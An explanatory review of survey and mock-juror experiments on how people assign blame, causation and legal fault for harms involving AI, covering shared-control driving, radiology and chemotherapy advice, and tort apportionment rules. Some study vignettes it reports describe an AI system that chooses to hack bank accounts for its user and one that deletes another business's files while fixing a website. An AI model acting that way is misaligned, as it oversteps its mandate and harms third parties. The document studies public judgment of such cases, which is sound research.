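# How far survey experiments on blame can guide AI liability and oversight design

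## How blame experiments work and why policymakers consult them

When a machine helps cause harm, someone has to decide whether the responsibility lies with the company that built it, the deployer (the company or body that put it to use), the overseer assigned to watch it, or the person who got hurt. Researchers use vignette experiments to study how ordinary people make that decision. These are surveys in which participants read different versions of a short invented case and then judge it. The cases have included crashes where a human and a machine share control of a car, medical errors, chatbots and AI agents. Scholars and officials cite the results in arguments about liability (who has to pay) and about how people should supervise AI systems.

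### From a story to a number

In a hypothetical case, a grocery chain runs delivery robots made by another company. One robot cuts through a park, misjudges a bend and hits a cyclist who is glancing at her phone, causing her $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages. A researcher writes two versions of the story that differ by one sentence. In one, the robot chose the route by itself; in the other, an employee of the chain, watching by video, approved it. The researcher recruits 200 people, randomly assigns each to read one version, and asks how much blame the grocery chain deserves, from 0 to 100. If the ratings average 45 among people who read that the robot chose and 60 among people who read that the employee approved, the treatment effect of that sentence is 15 points.

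Real experiments look much the same. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. They recruited British and American readers through Prolific, an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take paid surveys, and a little over fifty people read each version. Readers rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so the two ratings need not add up to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the average rating was 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's rating was 73.7 and the user's was 49.7. In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means, and its rating was almost the same, at 73.2.

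Random assignment lets researchers call a difference between the groups an effect. With enough participants, both groups contain about the same mix of cyclists, technology enthusiasts and harsh judges, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Methodologists call this internal validity. *Artifact Validity in Design Science Research (DSR)* (2025) summarizes Cook and Campbell's 1979 definition of the term as having justified causal conclusions. Here, the justified conclusion is only that this wording changed these readers' answers.

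Even treating the effect of a change in wording as the effect of the thing it describes requires an extra assumption. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that readers who learn one fact about a scenario revise their guesses about others. Readers told that a country is a democracy, for example, also revise their guesses about where it is. In the robot story, people who read that an employee approved the route may infer that the chain distrusted its robots, or that the employee had a clear view of the bend. The 15 points would then combine the effect of human approval with the effects of those inferences. The bank story has a similar problem. Carro and Lagnado attribute the shift to the AI's autonomy, but the same change in wording also turns the user from someone who wants money into someone who orders a crime.

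### What the scale measures

"Blame" in this literature covers at least five different questions: who caused the harm, who deserves moral criticism for it, who should suffer for it, whom the law holds answerable, and who should pay. One respondent can believe, without contradiction, that the robot caused the crash, that the employee deserves the criticism, that nobody should be punished, and that the chain's insurer should pay. Much of the trouble in applying these findings to law starts with construct validity, which is whether a question measures the concept the researcher names.

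People's judgments about cause, blame and liability differ in the data. In the version of the bank story where the user ordered the crime, readers gave the AI 62.2 for causing the loss and 47.4 for blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions made with AI advice, defined liability as a duty to compensate the people harmed and measured it separately. The patterns that linked judgments of cause to judgments of blame did not extend to liability. Findings about blame are therefore weak evidence of who people think should pay compensation.

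For how people get from an event to blame, many researchers start from the Path Model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe as a series of checks, with each answer deciding what the person considers next:

1. Something happened that violates a norm.
2. Did an agent cause it? If a branch falls on the cyclist, people may feel sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame.
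3. Did the agent do it on purpose? If so, people look at the agent's reasons, and good reasons shrink the blame.
4. If the harm was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have prevented it (capacity)? Capacity includes both foreseeing the event and having the means to stop it. People blame the agent only if they find, or take for granted, both.

Most accidents with machines fall on the unintentional path. The employee who approved the robot's route did not mean to hurt anyone, so her blame should depend on whether checking routes was her job and whether the video showed the bend in time. This is why so many experiments vary what an overseer could see or how much power she had to intervene. Malle and colleagues concede that direct evidence on obligation is sparse, because most studies use stories in which the duty is obvious. This gap matters for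 AI, where the extent of an overseer's or deployer's duty is often in dispute. The evidence on capacity is better. In one experiment they cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. Merely mentioning an override button in a vignette might likewise lead people to blame an overseer more.

Other psychologists doubt that the checks run in only one direction. Alicke (2000) had earlier objected that models built from decision stages prescribe how rational people should assign blame. Replying to Malle and colleagues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman suggests that blame and causal judgment may influence each other. If so, a rating of cause already reflects some blame, and people answer the five questions less independently than the questionnaire's format implies.

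Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the Path Model in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* by giving 199 American mock jurors (participants who decide an invented case as a juror would) stories of harm involving generative AI. The participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causation, intention, obligation and capacity, and later divided the fault among the parties in percentages. When their answers placed one party higher on the path than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares fell within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% under shuffling. The Path Model is therefore good at predicting who gets more fault but poor at predicting how much, which courts need to know.

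### One accident under different rules

Tort law, the body of rules on compensating wrongful harm, is mostly state law in the United States, and its most common claim is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. The cyclist might argue that a careful grocery chain would not have sent robots down that path. If she proves negligence, the chain owes her the $100,000, less any deduction for her own carelessness.

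Under strict product liability, the cyclist could recover the same $100,000 from the manufacturer by showing that it sold the robot in a defective condition and that the defect caused the crash, however careful its engineers had been. One rationale is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than the injured person can. Nguyen and colleagues note that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products. In the European Union, strict product liability extends to software and AI systems placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). A survey that measures how careless people think a manufacturer was is much more useful in a negligence dispute than in a dispute over whether the product was defective.

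The jury then apportions legal fault in percentages that add up to 100. The robot gets no share, whatever people feel about it, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. Suppose the jury assigns 10% to the cyclist for looking at her phone, 30% to the grocery chain and 60% to the manufacturer. The amount she receives depends on the rule in her state.

| Rule | She can recover | From whom |
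|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, each defendant liable for its own share | $90,000 | $30,000 from the chain, $60,000 from the manufacturer |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability | $90,000 | All of it from either defendant, as she chooses |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nobody, because she was partly at fault |

Joint and several liability matters most when a defendant cannot pay. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the cyclist collects $90,000 from the chain under that rule, but $30,000 if each defendant owes only its own share. A defendant 1% at fault can owe nearly everything. *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, by the law firm Kennedys, traces this to the view that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair. Most states have softened the rule. In some, only a defendant with more than half the fault is liable for the full amount, which here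 would include the manufacturer but not the chain.

Most states also compromise when the victim is partly at fault. According to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*, over 30 use modified comparative negligence, which reduces the award by the victim's share of fault and eliminates it once that share reaches 50 or 51%, depending on the state. About a dozen have no cut-off, and a few keep contributory negligence. In a state with a 51% bar, a cyclist with $100,000 in damages recovers $51,000 if found 49% at fault but nothing if found 51% at fault. A treatment effect of 15 points on separate 0-to-100 scales cannot show whether a jury would put the cyclist's share above or below the cut-off.

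What a percentage of fault measures is unsettled in the law as well as in the surveys. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) shows that there are at least two methods of apportioning fault and that they lead to radically different outcomes.

### What policymakers want from the answers

Policymakers have turned to experiments partly because they lack court cases. In its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on AI liability, the European Commission wrote that the problems it wanted to solve had not yet arisen in any court case. Surveys can at least show how people react to accidents that have not happened. A rule-maker might want three things from those reactions, and each requires different assumptions to get from a survey rating to a rule.

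Predicting verdicts requires the longest chain of assumptions. The survey respondents must resemble the people who sit on juries. Their private ratings must track the percentages that a jury would enter on a verdict form after days of evidence, a judge's instructions and deliberation. They must judge an invented cyclist as they would judge a real one when their decision would cost somebody money. The dispute must also reach a jury rather than settle. Nearly all of these assumptions concern external validity, which is how far a result holds for people, settings, times and measures other than those in the study. Koehler and Meixner (2014), in *Jury Simulation Goals*, argue that the required standard depends on the purpose. A researcher testing a theory of blame can concentrate on internal validity, while one who wants to describe real juries or persuade policymakers also needs conditions that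 resemble a trial.

A regulator designing oversight might instead consult an experiment that finds people blame an overseer more when she had a stop button. This finding would justify a rule about stop buttons only if overseers expected the blame, the expectation changed how they worked, and the change prevented accidents. A vignette experiment normally tests none of this. Similarly, a notice telling users to check the AI's output may well lower the blame that readers assign to the company, but that is not evidence that anyone checks. However, a regulator designing oversight can often use a finding that shows only the direction of an effect, while someone forecasting verdicts needs to know its size.

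Learning what the public thinks is fair seems the most natural use of these experiments, since they ask people for their opinions. This use requires a sample that represents the public and respondents who are judging the rule itself. People's judgment of one accident involving a cyclist is a poor guide to what they would say about a rule covering every robot in the country, especially once they saw who would pay. No survey can determine whether the law should follow public blame at all.

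An experiment can easily measure something other than what it is meant to inform, as the European Commission's own study shows. *Behavioural study on the link between challenges of artificial intelligence* (Mosoreanu, Ulicna and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 8,079 adults in eight countries for the Commission. Each participant considered one product (a robot lawnmower, a grocery-carrying robot or a smart irrigation system), read a mock news article about an accident with it, and then read three mock interviews in which a legal expert explained three different liability regimes. People were less willing to buy the product if, after an accident, they would have to prove somebody else's fault to be compensated for their own loss. They were more willing if another party was strictly liable or if the law eased the burden of proof. When the product had injured a third party, participants preferred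 a low risk of having to pay compensation themselves, and this preference was stronger when the victim could easily get the money elsewhere.

That last result suggests some concern for fairness. But the study measured willingness to buy, which bears on how fast AI products spread and only indirectly on who should pay for the harm they cause. The Commission also acknowledged that three household products could not represent sectors such as healthcare or education. It used the study to support a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their loss. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file, the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, after the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary.

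## Experiments on crashes where a human and a machine share control

Some driving systems already split the work between a person and a machine, which researchers call shared control. Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving while the person watches and stands ready to take over. With Toyota's Guardian, the person drives and the machine can step in during an emergency. In two early fatal crashes, of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, neither the machine nor the human braked in time.

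Findings from experiments on stories like these conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers often compared different things. In some experiments, people blamed the human more. In others, they blamed the machine more, or blamed whichever driver broke the rules, human or machine.

### Two drivers and one pedestrian

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020). Most of their stories put two drivers in one car. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors and should intervene if the primary driver errs. Study 1 tested all four pairings: a human primary driver with a machine secondary driver, the reverse, two humans, and two machines. Studies 2 and 3 kept the two human-machine pairings and added an ordinary car with only a human driver and a fully automated car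 with only a machine.

In every two-driver story the primary driver keeps the car in its lane. What happens next depends on the case:

- **Bad intervention.** Staying in the lane would hurt nobody, but the secondary driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. Only the secondary driver has made a mistake.
- **Missed intervention.** Staying in the lane will kill a pedestrian, and swerving into the next lane would hurt nobody. The secondary driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Both drivers have made a mistake.

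The team recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk and paid them 30 to 60 cents each. After exclusions, Study 1 had 786 participants, Study 2 had 779 and Study 3 had 973 (or 931, according to a summary attached to the article). Each participant read about one type of car and judged one crash of each kind. They rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much that driver caused the death, each on a 100-point scale. For the machine's rating in Studies 2 and 3, some participants rated the car itself and others rated the company that made it.

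For the main analysis, the team combined the blame and causation ratings and called the result blame, so the gaps below mix the two.

| Study | What was at stake | Bad intervention: driver who erred minus driver who did not | Missed intervention: human minus machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One death or none | 64.3 points | 16.9 points |
| 2 | One death or none | 57.6 points | 17.5 points |
| 3 | Five deaths or one | 11.9 points | 3.6 points |

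When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver, and they blamed a machine about as much as a human. The difference was 2 points in Study 1 and 3 points in Study 2. The team did not count the Study 1 difference as reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

When both erred, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The Study 2 estimate is a cleaner measure of this gap because it comes only from the 382 participants who read about cars shared by a human and a machine. The Study 1 estimate also draws on responses about cars with two humans or two machines, where participants were not dividing blame between a person and a machine.

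Study 3 turned the crashes into dilemmas. In its missed intervention, the car stays on course and kills five pedestrians when swerving would have killed one. The human still got more blame, which Awad and Levine count as a replication, but the gap was about a fifth of its earlier size. In the bad-intervention cases, choosing the deadlier option raised a driver's rating by only 12 points, compared with about 60 for the plain mistakes in the other studies, so many readers apparently did not see it as much of a mistake. Awad and Levine point out that a German ethics commission rejected trading one bystander's life for others. The gap may have shrunk because both drivers got less blame, which left less to divide unequally. The human also got more blame, but by a smaller margin, when the team retold the missed intervention as a news article and when it surveyed a sample matched to the US population.

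### Why a human partner lowers the machine's blame

The 17-point gap could arise because people are hard on the human, easy on the machine, or both. Awad and Levine could check whether people are easy on the machine, because their stories paired the same machine error with either a human or another machine. A machine driver scored 57.2 with a human monitor and 68 with a machine monitor. A machine monitor scored 53.4 with a human driver and 68 with a machine driver. In Study 2, a machine scored 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when it drove with a human monitor, and 48.5 when it was the monitor.

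The machine made the same mistake each time, so a change in its error can't explain the drop. The questionnaire didn't force the drop either, since participants rated each party separately. The paper leaves the cause open. It mentions that people tend to explain why something happened by citing a voluntary act rather than a physical event, and that readers may be unsure which of the two a machine's decision is.

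Experiments set in an office provide matching evidence about how people judge the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants on a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants held the human member more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 points out of 100 in the first experiment (47.8 against 40.8) and by up to 14 in the others. This happened even when participants imagined being the human member, although people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves.

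Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as having real discretion. Their analysis supported this explanation but not a rival one, that people think AI lacks the mental abilities needed for responsibility. However, the evidence for the mechanism is correlational, and the team did not preregister the studies. Still, the explanation fits Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, in which people blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime itself.

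Another explanation is that people blame a human merely for having had the option to act. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers assign more responsibility to a person who could in theory have taken control, even if that person had no time or ability to do so.

An online experiment with 250 licensed drivers found something similar. In its stories, a partially automated car suddenly signals its driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. The driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but gave them about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones, whether or not the distraction was deliberate. They did not blame the car or its manufacturer more when the driver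 was less able to act. In the statistical model, the driver's responsibility rating was about 56 points above the manufacturer's and 65 above the car's.

This is hard to reconcile with the Path Model, which predicts that people will blame someone less for failing to prevent something that person could not prevent. Readers may have been judging an earlier decision, since many explained that the driver had chosen to use the car and had accepted the duty to supervise it. The stories did not mention how bad people are at watching a machine for long periods, so the experiment cannot show whether readers who knew this would have blamed the driver less.

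People even assign some of this responsibility to passengers. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants that compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held both occupants of driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected these occupants to have foreseen the possible consequences of using a driverless car, but did not think they had more control.

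### When people blame the machine more

The direction of blame often reverses when there is no human partner. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used crash stories with a single driver, either human or machine, and each participant read about only one kind of driver. In the first study, 198 people judged six crashes in simple or complex situations. Overall, they blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes.

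The second study, with 317 people and five crashes each, added novel situations, which a driver would rarely meet and could not have trained for. Participants again blamed machines more than humans in novel and complex situations, but the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. Averaged over both kinds of driver, blame was about 73 out of 100 per crash in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers concede that the differences between humans and machines may look small on a 100-point scale.

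Franklin and colleagues found that participants who read about machine drivers were more likely to expect a mistake. This is evidence against the idea that people punish machines for falling short of high expectations.

Liu and Du also compared separate crashes, but their cars had both a human driver and an automated system. The automation caused the crash in one story, and the human caused it in another. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than to the human when the human did. They also wanted more compensation for the victim and judged the crash to be more severe, whether it had injured or killed somebody. Liu and Du suggest that automation-caused crashes provoke stronger negative feelings,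 which then increase the blame. The compensation result is unusual because most of these experiments don't include questions about money.

Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, found both directions within one experiment. They surveyed 301 people in the UK and then another 988 whom they selected to match the population by age, gender and race. Participants read about driving and air traffic control under one of three arrangements, and rated a human and an AI operator from 1 to 10:

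| Arrangement | What went wrong | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | The human misjudged the situation because the AI had miscalculated | AI |
| AI as a trainee | The AI misjudged the situation and its human supervisor failed to intervene | Human |
| AI as a manager | The AI, in full control, misjudged the situation | AI |

Across the three arrangements, the AI received about half a point more blame than the human in air traffic control and 0.7 points more in driving. The exception is the trainee story, in which the machine leads and the human fails to intervene, as with Autopilot. Awad and Levine's finding therefore reappears in a different country and, in the air traffic version, a different industry.

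The tool and manager stories are harder to interpret. People blamed the human operator about as much when an AI manager controlled everything as when the AI was only a tool, even though the human could not intervene under an AI manager. Some of these ratings may reflect general attitudes to human and AI operators more than a judgment of the particular failure. Each arrangement also involved a different kind of mistake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the machine's rank from the effect of the mistake.

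### How the comparison can reverse the result

Suppose the grocery chain with the delivery robots also runs delivery vans, and a van hits a cyclist waiting at a red light. A researcher writes three versions of the crash. In the first, an employee drives alone and fails to brake. In the second, the van drives itself with nobody aboard and fails to brake. In the third, the van drives while an employee monitors it, and neither of them brakes. The average blame ratings below are all invented.

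| Version | Employee | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Employee drives alone | 68 | – |
| Van drives alone | – | 76 |
| Van drives, employee monitors | 75 | 58 |

The researcher could report three findings, all true of the same public. Comparing the two solo crashes, she could report that people blame machines 8 points more than humans for the same mistake. Using only the shared crash, she could report that people blame humans 17 points more than machines. She could also report that a human monitor reduces the van's blame by 18 points.

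The two comparisons are useful for different questions, and neither can replace the other. If the monitoring employee and the van's maker are arguing over who should pay the cyclist, the relevant ratings are those from the shared crash. If the chain wants to know whether replacing its drivers with driverless vans would expose it to more public anger per crash, the relevant ratings are those from the two solo crashes.

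Much of the conflict in the literature fits Mei and colleagues' summary of earlier research, which is that people tend to blame machines more when there is one driver and humans more when a human and a machine share the driving. Franklin and colleagues compared solo crashes and found more blame for machines, while Awad and Levine compared partners who had both failed in one crash and found more blame for humans.

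But this cannot be the whole explanation. Awad and Levine's bad interventions also include separate crashes, one where a human monitor wrongly swerves and one where a machine monitor does. They found almost no difference in blame between the two, whereas Liu and Du found more blame for the automation. One possible reason is that the mistake was obvious. Swerving off a safe course into a pedestrian is plainly wrong for any driver, so readers may not need to consider who did it. Franklin and colleagues' inconclusive result for simple situations is consistent with this. In harder situations, readers have more room to excuse the driver and may excuse a human more readily. Nobody has tested this explanation directly across the two designs, and it does not account for Liu and Du's result.

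*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) provides better evidence that a clear violation can affect blame more than whether the driver is a human or a machine. In three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine acted independently in stories about driving, medicine and the military. People blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and this effect did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, again regardless of which was human.

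In their stories, neither agent was supervising the other, so unlike in Awad and Levine's missed interventions, no person had the job of catching the machine's mistake. This may be why the extra blame for humans disappeared. It also means the result fits a collision between a driverless car and a human driver better than a crash in a car that a human and a machine control together.

Awad and Levine's data do not support the idea that people blame the human more mainly because the human has the last chance to act, as an Autopilot driver does. In missed interventions, the secondary driver scored 2 points lower than the primary driver in Study 1, 7 points lower in Study 2 and 2 points higher in Study 3. People blamed the human more than the machine whether the human was driving or monitoring. Mei and colleagues' trainee story cannot settle the question, because they had no matching story in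 which a machine supervised a human trainee.

The employee's share of the blame also depends on which parties the researcher asks about. Suppose she adds the van's maker, and readers give it 60. If she converts the ratings into shares, the employee's share falls from 56% to 39%, even though readers rate the employee the same as before. Awad and Levine's participants each rated either the car or the company, never both. The main analysis treats the two as one party, although a court could assign fault only to the company of the two.

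Naming the manufacturer may also change how people divide responsibility. Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, studied public comments on the Uber crash and then ran an experiment modelled on it, with a distracted driver and a malfunctioning automated system. People assigned more responsibility to a professional test driver than to the car's manufacturer, but assigned an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equal responsibility. So the human does not always get more of the blame when both parties fail. The difference between the two drivers suggests that people expect more of someone whose job is to watch the machine, as is the case for many people who oversee other automated systems.

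### Evidence from people who work with machines

Readers of crash stories are bystanders, but *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which participants themselves interacted with either a human or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, that performed equally well. It covers 162 studies and statistically combines the results of the 146 that supplied enough data.

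Twelve of these studies measured how much responsibility (credit or blame) participants assigned to their partner. On average, participants assigned artificial partners about half a standard deviation less responsibility than human ones (Hedges' g = −0.51, 95% CI −0.72 to −0.30). This agrees with the missed-intervention results and the lending experiments, where people also treated a machine that shared a task with a person as less responsible than a human in the same role. The lower rating for artificial partners does not contradict the extra blame people assign to machines that drive alone, because every study in the review involved a partner.

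Results differ widely between studies. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 82% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average effect of half a standard deviation is a poor prediction for any particular setting.

Nine of the twelve studies are also vignettes of a kind, because participants took part online and only imagined working with the partner. The average gap in these studies was −0.63. In the other three, participants dealt with the partner in real time in a laboratory, and the gap was −0.19, which was not statistically significant. All the imagined interactions were online and all the real ones were in laboratories, so the review cannot separate the effect of imagining the interaction from the effect of taking part online. Three studies are also too few to show that the gap vanishes in real interactions, since their confidence interval (−0.59 to 0.21)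 includes both zero and the overall average effect.

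## Mock-juror experiments on medical AI and generative AI

Several research teams have asked mock jurors the questions a negligence jury has to answer in cases about medical AI and generative AI. Some asked whether a doctor had taken enough care, and one asked what percentage of the fault belonged to each party. The answers are in a form a court could use, but the mock jurors gave them after reading a short account of the case alone and online.

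### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked U.S. adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing something on a scan. For 652 participants, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and for another 682, a cancer. Participants answered one question, which Xi and Shroff (2025) quote in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Those who answered no had sided with the plaintiff.

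The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had also examined the scan, and it either found the abnormality or missed it too. Two of these versions added an error rate:

- When the AI missed the abnormality, some participants learned that its false omission rate was 1%. Of every 100 scans that it calls clear, one contains an abnormality.
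- When the AI found the abnormality, some participants learned that its false discovery rate was 50%. Of every 100 scans that it flags, 50 are false alarms.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in each version:

| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
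| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI found the abnormality. Compared with the version without AI, the plaintiff's share rose by about 17 points for the brain bleed (P = 0.01) and 14 points for the cancer (P = 0.04). When the AI also missed the abnormality, the plaintiff's share was 6 points lower than without AI in one story and 2 points lower in the other, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

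In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people expect AI to get everything right, so a radiologist who contradicts it looks careless. If so, telling people the AI's error rates would help the radiologist by correcting that expectation.

Another explanation is that participants treated the AI's result as evidence of how hard the scan was to read. If a machine found the bleed, a careful radiologist could probably have found it too. In the Path Model's terms, the AI's success suggests that the radiologist had the capacity to prevent the harm. A high rate of false alarms weakens that inference, because the AI may have flagged the bleed by chance. This explanation also fits the effect of the 1% rate better than Bernstein's does. A 1% rate makes the AI sound very good, which suggests that a bleed it missed was hard to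 see. That would explain why fewer participants sided with the plaintiff (34% instead of 50%).

The evidence that disclosing error rates helps is much weaker for cancer. The plaintiff's share was 7 points lower with one rate disclosed and 6 points lower with the other, but with about 136 people per version, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have viewed the two illnesses and their outcomes differently. The effect could also be equally modest in both stories, with chance exaggerating it in one and hiding it in the other.

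In court, the effect of an error rate would also depend on which side chose it and how the other side replied. Participants in the experiment heard one number and no reply. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, flags 100 and clears 900, and that 50 of the flagged scans and nine of the cleared ones contain a bleed. Then 50% of the flagged scans and 1% of the cleared ones are errors, which are the two rates used in the experiment. The AI also finds 50 of the 59 bleeds (85%) and correctly clears 891 of the 941 scans without one (95%). The radiologist's lawyer would tell the jury that half of the AI's flags are false, and the patient's lawyer would reply that it catches 85% of bleeds.

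### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

A doctor choosing a treatment also has to consider the standard care that other doctors would provide. Legal scholars had warned that tort law would punish doctors for following an AI's advice to depart from standard care, discouraging them from using helpful tools. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on a sample of about 2,000 US adults that matched the population by age, race and sex.

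Each participant read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. In each story, an AI system that her hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The team excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but the results held when it included everyone.

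An overlapping team ran the experiment again in 2023 with 1,202 Americans. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, report the results, which appear here beside the original ones from 2020:

| AI recommended | Doctor | Patient received | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
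| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants gave the doctor credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. In the 2020 data, following the AI added 1.2 points on average and providing standard care added 0.7. A doctor was therefore much better off accepting standard advice than rejecting it. But contrary to what the legal scholars had predicted, the doctor gained nothing by rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the standard dose.

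The pattern held in 2023, but the effects were much smaller. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, so the first survey would have been a poor guide to the size of the effect in the second. The two surveys used different online panels and took place three years apart, so the drop could reflect differences between the participants or changing attitudes to AI.

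Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it (5.31 versus 6.03).

These results largely agree with those of Bernstein and colleagues. In both sets of stories, doctors who went against an AI that turned out to be right fared worse than doctors who went along with an AI that turned out to be wrong. The studies seem to differ on whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor, but they made different comparisons. Tobia and colleagues conclude that accepting standard advice reduces the risk of liability, but they had no version without AI, so their finding only compares accepting the advice with rejecting it. Bernstein and colleagues did have a version without AI, and compared with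 it, agreeing with an AI that also missed the abnormality did not reliably help radiologists. This suggests that the gap between doctors who contradicted a correct AI and those who agreed with a wrong one is mostly a penalty for the contradiction. These studies offer no comparable evidence for treatment decisions.

These results do not show that avoiding AI would reduce a hospital's liability. Every case in the experiments involves a patient who has been harmed, and a useful AI makes such harm less common. Suppose that every missed brain bleed led to a trial and that verdicts followed the percentages in the first table. Without AI, 100 missed bleeds would lead to about 56 verdicts against radiologists. With an AI that flagged every bleed the radiologists still missed, 77 missed bleeds would lead to the same number of verdicts. The AI would therefore lead to fewer verdicts if it prevented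 more than 23 of the original 100 misses.

Ratings from potential jurors can also overstate a doctor's risk. A US judge can end a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the patient. A doctor who rejected the AI's nonstandard advice and gave care that was indisputably standard might never face a jury, so that doctor may be safer than the average rating of 4.55 suggests.

### Removing the AI from the list of parties

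In the medical stories, participants judged only the doctor. Harm from generative AI often involves a company that deployed the system, a person who used it and a victim who may also have been careless. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among all three.

Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An action counted as fault only if a careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Participants had to pass a quiz on the definition but could retake it as often as they liked. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up.

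Each participant then judged two of four stories, in all of which the victim loses $100,000 and the deployer also developed the AI:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shares recordings in which she seems to have been kidnapped. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- A man gives his friend a diet plan written by an AI system and adds his own suggestion to fast. The friend ignores the plan's warning about kidney conditions, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
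- An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which trains on it and later reproduces long excerpts for other users. The novelist loses a book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes files belonging to an electronics store that shares the server.

The experiment had three rounds, with the same two stories in each:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
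2. The researchers explained that the AI system could not legally bear fault. Participants divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law turns fault into money. They then divided the fault a last time while a calculator showed what the victim could recover.

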